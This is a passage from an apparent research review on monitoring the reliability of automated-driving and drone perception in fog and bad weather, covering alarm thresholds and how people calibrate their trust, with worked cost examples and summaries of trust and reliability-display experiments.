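Other monitors use the detector's internal activity, which may contain traces of an object the detector missed. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combined signals from four layers of two detectors to predict whether an image contained a missed object. On KITTI, which has no bad weather, the AUROC was 0.84 for one detector and 0.91 for the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.85 for a monitor that used only confidence scores. The advantage almost disappeared on BDD100K, a more varied dataset that includes rain, snow and night, where the figures were 0.72 and 0.80, compared with 0.70 and 0.80.

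At the alarm threshold used in the test, the new monitor did much better with one of the detectors on BDD100K, missing 13% of the images with errors instead of 42%. Keser and Knoll don't report how many error-free images each monitor flagged, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from raising more alarms.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that people can read. It groups BDD100K images by weather, place, time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast, then learns in which groups a detector tends to miss objects. An engineer can turn the groups into entries in an operational design domain. It found ten groups and marked two as unreliable: dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and some city streets on overcast days. It marked snowy city streets by day as reliable, which an engineer should question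 before copying it into a specification.

The monitor did less well as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested it on images within the domain it had helped to define, and counted a miss as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with a stopped car. The monitor raised false alarms in only 3% of images but caught none of the hazardous misses. A neural network caught about 85% of them but raised false alarms in 77% of images. Only about 0.5% of images, roughly a dozen, contained hazardous misses, so the comparison is rough. For misses of any kind, two standard methods did no better than random alarms.

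### The threshold problem

Every monitor of this kind needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes, and its perception is degraded in 200 of them. A sensitive setting detects 90% of the degraded minutes but raises false alarms in 5% of the clear ones. A strict setting detects 70% of the degraded minutes but raises false alarms in only 1% of the clear ones.

| Setting | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
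|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Strict | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |

The sensitive monitor sounds accurate, yet nearly three in four of its alarms are false, because clear minutes outnumber degraded ones by 49 to 1. In general, if a share p of minutes is degraded, and the monitor catches a share r of those and raises false alarms in a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are true = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

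The sensitive setting detects 40 more degraded minutes than the strict one but produces 392 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if missing a degraded minute is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true if the alarm only slows the car a little. If the alarm is a signal for the driver to take over, a driver who gets a false one every 20 minutes of clear driving may start to ignore them. A designer can use both settings, the sensitive one to reduce speed and the strict one to alert the driver.

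The share of alarms that are true depends on the climate as well as the monitor. In a foggy region where 2,000 of every 10,000 minutes are degraded, the sensitive setting would give 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% would be true. A carmaker that tests its alarm there could be surprised by complaints from drivers in a dry region, where a larger share of alarms would be false. The monitor could use a weather feed to switch to the sensitive setting when fog is likely.

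Some recent results are worse than these. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor reads a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames, and its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that read one frame at a time. When it was set to catch 50% of the frames with a missed object, it raised false alarms in 24% of the other frames. The false alarm rate rose to 64% when it caught 90%, and to 76% when it caught 95%. The test had 918 frames with an error and 5,101 without, so at the 90% setting only about 20% of alarms would be true, compared with 15% if frames were picked at random.

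Detecting individual perception errors is harder than detecting bad weather, because an error can be a single missed object in one frame, whereas fog usually lasts for minutes and affects the whole image. A weather monitor should therefore be more accurate than an error monitor, but its maker still has to report both its false alarms in ordinary driving and the share of bad conditions it detects.

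### How monitors fail

A monitor can correctly detect a loss of reliability but do so too late. Averaging readings over ten seconds removes many false alarms, but a car at 25 m/s travels 250 m in that time, almost three times the distance it needs to stop. The US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of software, which has to detect degraded cameras before the driver needs to act. Aher's lead times are in units of severity, not seconds, so they don't show whether a warning would come soon enough. Fog may take an hour to thicken by half the severity scale, or a car may drive into a dense bank in two seconds.

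Monitors that learn from examples also have trouble with conditions missing from their training. Aher's twelve problems do not include dead pixels or a wiper crossing the lens, and the artificial images combine at most two problems at a time. On a real motorway in winter, spray, a dirty windscreen, reflections and motion blur can occur together. Aher expects low health scores for such mixtures, which is safer than scoring them too high but may cause many false alarms.

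A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector can fail along with it. If glare has turned part of the image white, neither can recover what was there, and the monitor may mistake the smooth white area for sky. More software that processes the same image helps only a little. Radar, a rain sensor or a weather report can fail too, but probably not at the same moment and for the same reason.

A monitor can flicker when conditions are close to its threshold. In one of Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, with heavy rain, fog and a tree partly covering the stop sign, the detectors' average score rose above 0.75 when the car was about 20 m from the sign, immediately dropped, and did not stay high until the car was about 8 m away. A warning tied directly to such a score would switch on and off within a second or two.

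Abraham and colleagues' design uses separate thresholds for switching the alarm on and off, called a hysteresis band, to keep it from switching repeatedly when the health score hovers around one value. Suppose the score wavers between 0.78 and 0.82. With a single threshold at 0.80, the alarm changes state at every crossing. If it switches on below 0.75 and off above 0.85, it doesn't change state, but it comes on later than it would with the single threshold as fog thickens. Switching on below 0.80 and off above 0.85 avoids that delay, but the alarm stays on a little longer than necessary after the fog has thinned.

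## Why trust cannot be set once

When a monitor detects fog, somebody still has to act on it, perhaps by checking a result or taking the wheel. Users would find it easier to rely on the system equally in all weather. How much they would lose by doing so depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does.

### What a fixed level of reliance costs

Suppose a person can either accept a system's result or check it. A check costs k, and an error that nobody catches costs L. Assume for now that a check catches every error. If the system's reliability is R, accepting a result costs (1 − R)L on average and checking it costs k, so relying on the system is cheaper when

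R > 1 − k/L

If an uncaught error is 20 times as bad as having to make a check, k/L is 0.05, and the person should rely on the system whenever it is more than 95% reliable.

Suppose the system is 99.5% reliable in clear weather and 80% reliable in fog, and that 100 of every 1,000 tasks take place in fog.

| Policy | Cost of 900 clear tasks | Cost of 100 foggy tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 4.5L | 20L | 24.5L |
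| Always check | 45L | 5L | 50L |
| Check only in fog | 4.5L | 5L | 9.5L |
| Check only in clear weather | 45L | 20L | 65L |

The average reliability is 97.6%, which is above the 95% threshold, so someone who knew only that figure would always rely on the system. That would cost 24.5L, more than two and a half times as much as checking only in fog. If 30% of tasks fell in fog, average reliability would be below 95%, and the same person would always check. That would cost 50L, compared with 18.5L for checking only in fog.

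People can drift into the worst policy, even though it may look absurd. A new owner follows it by watching the car closely through a sunny first month and relaxing by the first foggy morning.

The total of 9.5L is a best case, reached only if the person recognises every foggy task and the checks catch every error. If the person recognises only half of the foggy tasks, the total rises to 17L. Fog also makes checking harder for people too. If a check catches only a share c of the errors, it is worth making when c(1 − R)L > k. With c = 0.6, checking all the foggy tasks adds 5L for the checks and 8L for the errors they miss, which brings the total to 17.5L. If checks catch less than a quarter of the errors, they add more to the total than they remove, and it may be better to postpone the task.

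This model fits inspection better than driving. A crash is so much worse than a moment of attention that k/L might be one in ten thousand, and the driver should then supervise any system that is less than 99.99% reliable. That is why partial automation requires supervision in all weather. The driver's choice in fog is whether to use the system at all, and the same comparison applies if k is the extra effort of driving by hand and L(1 − R) includes the errors that a supervising driver fails to catch.

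### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A person can judge a system's reliability correctly on average and still incur a loss of 24.5L, so a single measure of whether trust matches reliability is not enough. In *Trust in automation*, the 2004 review that gave the field its usual definition of trust, Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity.

A person who believes the system in the example is right 97.6% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but in fog that belief is almost 18 percentage points too high.

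Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose fog cuts a system's reliability from 99.5% to 80%, but an inspector's estimate of it falls only from 98% to 96%. The inspector has adjusted in the right direction, but both estimates are above the 95% threshold for accepting results, so the inspector still accepts every one. A drop in trust saves money only if it crosses that threshold.

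Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function, which Lee and See call functional specificity, or to a particular moment. In the AAA's simulated rain, lane keeping failed more often than emergency braking, so a driver would have had reason to trust lane keeping less. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the surroundings. A driver with low temporal specificity may learn over a year that the car is a little worse than advertised, yet trust it equally on clear and foggy days.

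Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base their trust: what the system has done so far (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it to do (purpose). A user can only gather performance information about fog by using the system in fog. But a driver who knows that fog removes contrast from a camera image, or that the maker designed the system for fair weather, can lower their trust before anything goes wrong.

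### Why users learn the fog failure rate slowly

Many users can judge the system only by its performance, and they gather that evidence slowly. If the system is 80% reliable in fog, 33% of users (0.8⁵) will see no failures in their first five foggy tasks. Another 41% will see exactly one, which matches the true rate, and 26% will see two or more and may conclude that the system is right 60% of the time or less. If fog affects one task in ten, users need about 50 tasks to encounter five foggy ones. It takes 14 foggy tasks, or about 140 tasks in all, before 95% of users have seen at least one failure in fog.

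Users soon notice when a system fails one time in five, but rarer failures are harder to learn about from experience. Suppose a car makes a serious perception error on one foggy trip in 100, and on far fewer clear ones. About half of its drivers would make 69 foggy trips without seeing such an error. At ten foggy trips a year, that would take about seven years, and the maker would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

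The calculation also assumes that users see the failures, but an inspector usually can't tell when a drone has missed a crack. Users also stop learning about a system when they stop using it. A driver who has one fright and then switches the system off whenever it is foggy won't find out that an update has fixed the problem.

People may judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of objects correctly. Once a student felt they understood the initial level, the arm's reliability could rise, fall or stay the same. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed a change and again when they were confident of the new level. They made these judgements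 before they had seen enough to be objectively confident in them.

In this task, even someone who knew that the arm was either 50% or 75% reliable would need to see roughly 20 to 25 objects, which takes about a minute and a half at four seconds per object, to be 95% sure which it was. Furuya and colleagues' participants had nothing else to do and could see every mistake. An operator with three drones and a radio to answer will probably judge reliability on less evidence.

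### How trust moves after a success or a failure

In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested whether this pattern holds when failures are common. Seventy-five people each completed 40 trials of a memory task. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen earlier, received a suggestion from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

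Failures again changed trust more than successes did. Much of this pattern, which researchers call a negativity bias, is sound reasoning. If a user thinks the aid is either 90% or 70% reliable, a failure is three times as likely under the lower figure, while a success is only slightly less likely, so it takes four or five successes to offset one failure. When the possibilities are 99.5% and 80%, as in the fog example, it takes about 17. A driver who sees the car miss a hazard in fog and dismisses it as a single lapse is therefore making a larger mistake than one who sharply lowers their trust.

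Other reactions by participants were harder to justify. Trust fell further after the aid's failure if the participant's final answer was also wrong, although the aid had made the same mistake either way. On the road, this would mean that a driver who catches the car's error in fog loses less trust than one who hits something, even though both have seen the same evidence about the car. People seem to learn too little from near misses, which can show them the car's limits without a crash.

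When the aid was right, participants' trust in it rose more if they had first chosen the wrong picture themselves. This may matter in fog, when people make more mistakes. A driver who missed a parked van that the car detected could then trust the car more than one correct detection justifies.

Yang and colleagues didn't vary the conditions, so we can't tell from their results whether people would trust a system less only on foggy days after it failed in fog. This matters because, in the cost example, a user who responds to one foggy failure by checking everything from then on ends up worse off, going from 24.5L to 50L.

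The timing of failures also matters. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while people operated a robot whose reliability changed during the run. Yanco, a co-author, gives the details in *Designing Robots for Humans*. Participants had to keep the robot on the correct path without hitting anything, carry out secondary tasks and finish quickly, and their pay depended on their performance. Twelve people took part in the basic experiment and 16 in a version with feedback from the robot.

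A drop in reliability early in the run affected trust differently from a drop in the middle or at the end. Questionnaires at the end of a run can miss such differences because people remember the beginning and end best. The groups were small, so the result supports measuring trust throughout a run more than it shows how much an early failure matters. It also suggests that an owner who encounters fog in the first week may view the car differently from one who first encounters it after a year.

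### Constant and changing reliability

Long periods of steady performance by automation also affect users' attention. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do several tasks at once in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges for malfunctions. If the automation missed a malfunction, the green light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem on the gauge and press a key.

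Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between the two levels each block. Participants with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with constant reliability continued to catch a low share. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the participants who had had constant reliability improved but did not reach the other group's level.

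*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments, with 40 people in all, that compared automation of constant and changing reliability. A difference in how well people caught failures appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the participants' only task, everyone caught the failures efficiently and the difference disappeared. People can therefore still monitor automation whose reliability is constant, but when they are busy, they seem to take attention away from whatever has behaved predictably.

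Weather also makes reliability vary, but probably not often enough to keep users alert in the same way. In these experiments, the automation's reliability changed every ten minutes, and it failed at least twice in each block. A driver in a dry summer may see no failure for months, which is much closer to constant reliability, and the first thick fog of autumn then resembles the sudden shutdown. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could be a problem even with automation between 99% and 100% reliable, the range that matters for cars in clear weather, but they had not tested this.

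It was also surprising that people with the constant 56% automation monitored it no better than those with the constant 87.5%. Each level probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. If the finding is right, though, people can fail to watch a system that needs constant attention, as long as it is consistently bad. The pothole experiment is consistent with this, since its comparison group kept accepting most of the drone's answers during the storm.

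People differ a great deal in how much they trust automation and how readily that trust changes. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They also describe studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's barely changed. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that these differences make it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

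The evidence Lee and See collected gives little support for using a questionnaire to identify people likely to miss automation failures. In one experiment where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. One possible explanation is that people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust. Fleet operators should therefore be wary of screening staff by asking how they feel about automation.

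### When people adjust without help

There is also good evidence that people adjust their trust on their own. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck or a red light. In one condition, the first ten videos showed only successes, to create over-trust. In the other, they showed only failures, to create under-trust. Participants then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times. They repeated this on three occasions, once for each failure rate.

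After each of the 20 videos, participants rated their trust in the car in that situation. Their ratings quickly came to match the car's accuracy, whether the first ten videos had shown successes or failures. This is evidence against the idea that people cannot revise their first impressions.

Although participants' ratings had largely recovered from the misleading start, their decisions about taking over, which matter more on a real road, still depended on the first ten videos. Each video paused before the car acted so that participants could say whether they wanted to take control, and they could change that answer after seeing what the car did. People who had started with ten failures, for example, were less willing to revise a decision than people who had started with ten successes.

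*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which participants watched an autonomous drone on a test rig and could trigger an emergency landing while the experimenters disturbed it. It reports that the strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether people intervened, but made no notable difference to how quickly they reacted. Their sense of the risk was decisive, and they appeared to step in once it passed some internal threshold.

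People tolerated small disturbances and intervened in large ones, which is roughly what the cost rule recommends, though nobody had told them when to intervene. But they could see the drone being thrown about. A drone that photographs a bridge in windless fog flies steadily while its software misses cracks, so an observer would see no similar reason to intervene.

The evidence is fairly consistent with the idea that people adjust their trust when they can see failures. They adjust when failures are frequent and obvious and they have attention to spare, as in Ayoub and colleagues' videos and the gauge task when participants had no other duties, but they adjust poorly when they are busy or the errors leave no trace.

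Drivers also know something about fog before they use automation. If they can hardly see the road, they may reasonably suspect that the camera can't either. This inference is sound when the weather affects the eye and the camera alike. But it doesn't help drivers notice a drop of water on a lens that is out of their sight, and it could lead them to trust a car too little when its radar still works well.

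### Measuring trust and reliance separately

Ayoub and colleagues would have missed their main finding if they had measured only ratings or only behaviour. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence trust in autonomous systems, notes that changing a person's trust cannot force them to act differently. According to Lee and See, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

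The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. Yang and colleagues used a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which is quick enough to repeat 40 times. Ayoub and colleagues asked six questions about the situation just past, including how risky it was and whether the participant would have done better than the car. Longer questionnaires usually come at the end, so they miss changes during the run. But someone who has to rate a system every minute may watch it more carefully than they otherwise would.

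A trust rating of 80 on a slider has no exact meaning, so it can't be compared with a reliability of 80%. To test whether trust is calibrated, an experimenter can ask people how many of the next 100 results will be correct. The experimenter can also offer each person a choice between two bets, one that pays if the system's next result is right and one that pays with a known probability. The probability at which the person has no preference is their estimate of the system's reliability, and the money gives them a reason to answer honestly.

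Reliance is easier to observe because it shows in actions such as accepting a result, taking over or looking away from the road. It should be reported separately for each kind of weather. In the cost example, the ideal user relies on the system for all the clear tasks and none of the foggy ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. In the pothole experiment's comparison group, the gap between fine weather and the late storm was only 7 points, although the drone's reliability had fallen by 40 points.

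Some measures of reliance mix the person's behaviour with the system's performance. Ayoub and colleagues calculated an agreement fraction:

agreement = scenarios in which the person's first decision matched the car's result / all scenarios

Leaving the car in control matches a success, and taking over matches a failure. A participant who never took over would score 95% when the car failed in one video out of 20, and 70% when it failed in six. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing people who saw the same number of failures, but not for comparing scores across different failure rates. The other measure, the switch fraction, is the share of scenarios in which the person changed their decision after seeing what the car did.

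Even accurate measures of trust and reliance can appear to contradict each other, because reliance also depends on drivers' confidence in themselves. Suppose a driver thinks that in clear weather the car would handle a certain hazard correctly 88% of the time and that they would do so 90% of the time, so they take the wheel. In fog, their estimates fall to 70% for the car and 60% for themselves, so they leave the car in control. Their trust in the car has fallen by 18 points, but they rely on it more. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would report that the driver had become more cautious about using the car.

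Something similar may explain a result in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012). Drops in the robot's reliability changed people's trust, how often and when they switched its level of autonomy, and how well they thought they had performed. Yet their trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In the 2013 version with feedback, people divided control better between themselves and the robot, but their trust did not differ. In each kind of weather, experimenters should therefore record at least what people believe about the system, what they believe about their own ability, and what they do.

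### When fog itself lowers trust

People may trust a system less in fog even if it works as well as ever. If an experiment adds fog and makes the system unreliable at the same time, researchers cannot tell whether participants are responding to the failures or to the fog.

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, ran an online experiment in which this happened by design. The 239 participants watched recordings of a partially automated car driving through ten intersections. They rated their trust after each one and could press the space bar to indicate that they would take over. At a reliable intersection, the car began braking smoothly more than 60 m from the stop line. At an unreliable one, it braked hard from less than 25 m. Because bad weather degrades real perception systems, Liu and colleagues made the car less reliable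 in fog and snow:

| Share of smooth stops | Clear weather | Fog and snow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Included | Not included |
| 80% | Included | Included |
| 60% | Not included | Included |

If trust was lower in the 60% drives than in the 100% drives, the cause could be the hard braking, the fog or both. Only the 80% drives allow a comparison of clear and foggy weather at equal reliability. In one pair of these drives, the hard stops came at the ninth and tenth intersections in clear weather but at the sixth and tenth in fog, so trust had less time to fall in the clear drive. The other pair is fairer because the first hard stop came at the fifth intersection in both drives. Liu and colleagues wanted to predict trust, not to isolate the effect of fog, and they kept only one of the clear-weather drives for their main analysis.

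The study is more informative about how trust changes within a foggy drive. During a drive with two hard stops, average trust began at about 77, rose until the fifth intersection, and fell sharply after the first hard stop, at the sixth. It then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. The second hard stop lowered trust less than the first. Fog was present throughout, so it can't explain these changes.

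Liu and colleagues also sorted 138 participants into two groups by how their trust changed. The 102 "confident" people started with high trust and lost it slowly, while the 36 "skeptical" people started with less and lost it faster. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust with about 30% less error than one model for everyone. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped much less. Part of the 30% gain arose because the researchers formed the groups from the same trust ratings that the models then predicted, so a car that had to classify a new driver after a few minutes would do worse.

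Ayoub and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. They added fog or snow to the videos in which the car failed, and to three of the successful ones so that the weather alone would not reveal the outcome. Participants who asked to take over when they saw fog may have distrusted the car in general, or noticed that it tended to fail in fog. The second response would show the temporal specificity that Lee and See recommend, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

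The remedy is to test every combination of weather and reliability, including the unrealistic ones. Suppose such an experiment produced these average trust ratings:

| System | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80 | 65 |
| Unreliable | 60 | 40 |

Researchers who tested only the two realistic combinations, reliable in clear weather and unreliable in fog, would find a drop of 40 points and might attribute all of it to the failures. In the full table, fog alone accounts for 15 points and failures alone for 20, while the remaining 5 appear only when the two occur together.

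Whether the 15-point drop in trust is a mistake depends on the car. If radar keeps the car as reliable in fog as in clear air, the driver trusts it too little and may switch off a system that sees better than they do. If the car relies on cameras, the driver is right to be more cautious, and probably should be more cautious still. In the cost example, a user would have to lower their estimate from 99.5% to below 95% before checking anything, and a 15-point drop on a trust scale doesn't show whether they have.

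## Showing users how reliable the system is now

People may become more cautious when they see fog, but they can't tell from the fog whether the system's reliability has fallen from 99.5% to 99% or to 80%. A display can show them this by combining the maker's measurements for each kind of weather with a runtime monitor's estimate of current conditions.

The display is useful only if it changes what people do. In the cost example, the cheapest policy was to check the system only in fog, so a good display would lead people to check more often in fog without adding many checks in clear weather. A display that raises or lowers people's trust equally in all weather doesn't achieve this.

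### A gauge or a few levels

A continuous gauge shows small changes and whether reliability is rising or falling. It also lets users choose their own thresholds, which is useful because checks are more of a burden for some users than for others. But the scale can make an important change look small. If reliability falls from 99.5% to 94%, it crosses the 95% threshold in the cost example and errors become twelve times as common, but the needle on a gauge from 0 to 100% moves only about a twentieth of its range. A gauge of expected errors would make the change obvious, because it would go from 1 in 200 to 12 in 200.

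If the display has only a few levels, the designer sets the thresholds for the user. Levels are quicker to read, and two are enough for someone whose only choice is whether to check. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, point out that even well-educated adults struggle with simple questions about probability, but labels such as "low uncertainty" can mislead too. In their study, ten experts in digital construction tools tried two versions of a program that supports decisions in a renovation project. The experts adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability it indicated. Fröhlich and colleagues recommend combining several levels of detail, such as a traffic light and an explanation. The test was small, but the advice is sensible because a user can glance at the colour and read the explanation when there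 is time.

### Cause, current view and forecast

A display can also show the cause of a drop in reliability, such as "camera blinded by sun", which tells a driver that the problem may end at the next bend. A drone operator who sees "water on lens" knows to land and wipe the lens. Knowing the cause helps people limit their distrust to the affected function, such as lane keeping on a snowy road.

However, a named cause takes time to read, and the monitor has to diagnose the problem as well as detect it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator may land the drone to clean a lens that was already clean. The display should be able to show "cause unknown".

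Another option is to show what the system currently detects. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty on Display* that the screens in Tesla's and Waymo's cars show whether the system has recognised an object, such as a dog, or left it as an ambiguous white dot. A passenger who sees a cyclist in the street but not on the screen knows that the system has missed something, which a confidence score would not reveal. This works only if the passenger can see what the system misses. In thick fog both may miss the cyclist, and the screen then looks the same as it would on an empty road. The designer could shade the area where the system can't currently detect a pedestrian, so that people don't assume it is empty.

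A forecast helps people before they commit to a task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters online. Participants could steer the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Before some tasks, they read a rating of the robot's confidence in reaching the goal (very bad, bad, fair, good or very good), based on 100 simulated runs.

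With these forecasts, participants failed significantly less often than with none, and they abandoned more tasks. Giving up was often sensible, because they lost three bonus points for it and five for a failure. The forecasts helped people use the robot better but did not significantly raise their stated trust in it. However, the simulations used the same map as the task, so the forecasts were much better informed than a weather forecast for a drone flight could be.

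In *SafeSpect*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2025) designed a headset display for pilots who inspect building façades by drone. It draws the route home in the air and colours it to forecast whether the battery can cover the distance. Of the 15 people who tested the display in virtual reality, 11 praised this feature, and one said it helped with planning the rest of the flight. A similar forecast of light or fog could help an operator decide which part of a bridge to photograph first.

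### Sight, sound, vibration and voice

A visual display can stay on without interrupting anyone and can show a lot of detail, but people have to look at it. A sound reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, though other noise can mask it. Noise doesn't mask vibration in the steering wheel, but only drivers who are holding the wheel can feel it, and it can't easily indicate why the system has become less reliable.

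A spoken message can give both a cause and an action, but the driver has to listen to the end to hear both. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared two ways for a dashboard robot to speak to drivers. One gave an instruction and its reason together, while the other gave the reason only if the driver asked. Of 30 drivers, 18 preferred to hear everything at once, but others found the long messages distracting. When drivers had to ask for the reason, nine never did, so information available only on request may not reach the people who need it.

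When reliability falls slowly, an unobtrusive visual display with a sound when the level changes seems a reasonable default. Vibration and voice are better kept for when the person has to act.

### What continuous displays achieved

The most direct evidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a computer aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence and how this had changed.

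Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that information about current reliability is more useful than an average, at least for experts who practise with it many times.

Early research on cars used simple pictures to show uncertainty. In 2013, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a schematic uncertain face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear to the car. Drivers who saw the face kept a longer time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed. The same year, Helldin and colleagues tested a display that used seven bars to show the car's uncertainty in snow. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer on other tasks but took over faster when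 necessary. The display seems to have helped them choose when to look up.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment in which Seppelt and Lee gave drivers continuous feedback, including sound, about the limits of their car's automation. The drivers understood those limits better and kept a longer time to collision when traffic forced them to brake hard.

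*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested a finer scale in fog. Thirty-four people searched for targets on a tablet while riding in a simulated self-driving car that could ask them to take over. Half of them saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. They matched their trust and gaze to the conditions better than the other half did, and took over more safely. Both groups could see the fog, so the heartbeat evidently added to what people noticed for themselves.

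Its scale could be better, though, because the heart rate rose in equal steps as visibility fell in equal steps, while contrast changes unevenly with visibility. The percentages below come from the contrast law.

| Visibility | Heartbeat per minute | Contrast a black object keeps at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 74% |
| 701 m | 80 | 65% |
| 396 m | 110 | 47% |
| 91 m | 140 | 4% |

The first increase of 30 beats represents a small loss of contrast, but the last represents the loss of almost all the contrast that remained. A designer should base the scale on measured reliability, or at least on how far the system can see relative to the car's stopping distance.

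### A gauge that people ignored

The pothole experiment is the main evidence that a gauge may not be enough. A gauge in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's reliability, and everyone could see and hear the storm. Yet the group with only the gauge kept relying on the drone for most spots.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain this. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 spots. The designers estimated that this was enough to inspect 14 by hand and leave the rest to the drone, allowing 10 seconds to reach each spot. The storm affected the last 16 spots, so participants could have inspected nearly all of those themselves.

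Okamura and Yamada suggest that participants saw the gauge but had not yet learned what it implied for their choice. The differences from the icing experiment support this. The instructor pilots were experts and could see the results of their decisions over 28 approaches. The drone operators were members of the public who never learned whether an inspection had been correct, and a drop on a gauge may mean little to people who have never seen the errors it predicts.

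### Prompts triggered by over-trust

The other groups in the pothole experiment had the same gauge, plus a prompt that appeared only when they seemed to over-trust the drone. The software flagged a choice if the participant pressed "Auto" when a person would probably have been more accurate than the drone. If it had also flagged at least one of the two previous choices, it gave the prompt immediately after the button press, too late to change that choice but in time to influence the next one.

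| Prompt | People | Manual inspections, fine weather | Manual inspections, late in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% |
| Written sentence | 29 | 17% | 63% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% |

All four prompted groups made significantly more manual inspections in the storm than in fine weather. The written sentence, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. It was the only prompt that mentioned the participant's choice, while the others signalled only that something was wrong. People also needed it less as the storm went on. It appeared for 45% of that group at the tenth spot and 7% at the fifteenth, while the share of the cartoon drone group who saw their prompt rose from 47% to 63%.

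The effect on performance was less clear. The group with the written sentence was right 72% of the time late in the storm, compared with 60% for the group with no prompt, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The written-sentence group's ability to tell potholes from sound road improved significantly, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38.

The sentence is also close to an instruction, so someone could obey it without understanding the drone's reliability. Obeying was always right in this experiment because the experimenters had set the drone's success rate. A real system has to estimate both its own reliability and the user's, and if either estimate is wrong, it may lead people away from good decisions.

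Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating a person's ability from practice runs, then multiplying that estimate by a factor for how willing the person is to do the task by hand. A busy person who would be right 86% of the time might have a factor of 0.8, so the system would prompt them only when its own reliability fell below 69%. This would reduce prompts to people whose time is better spent elsewhere, but in a safety-critical task the designer shouldn't let a dislike of checking lower the threshold too far.

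Prompts are best used to supplement an always-on display. A prompt can correct someone who has ignored the display, but it appears only after they have made a doubtful choice, and it can't help them plan.

### More trust, but not always better judgement

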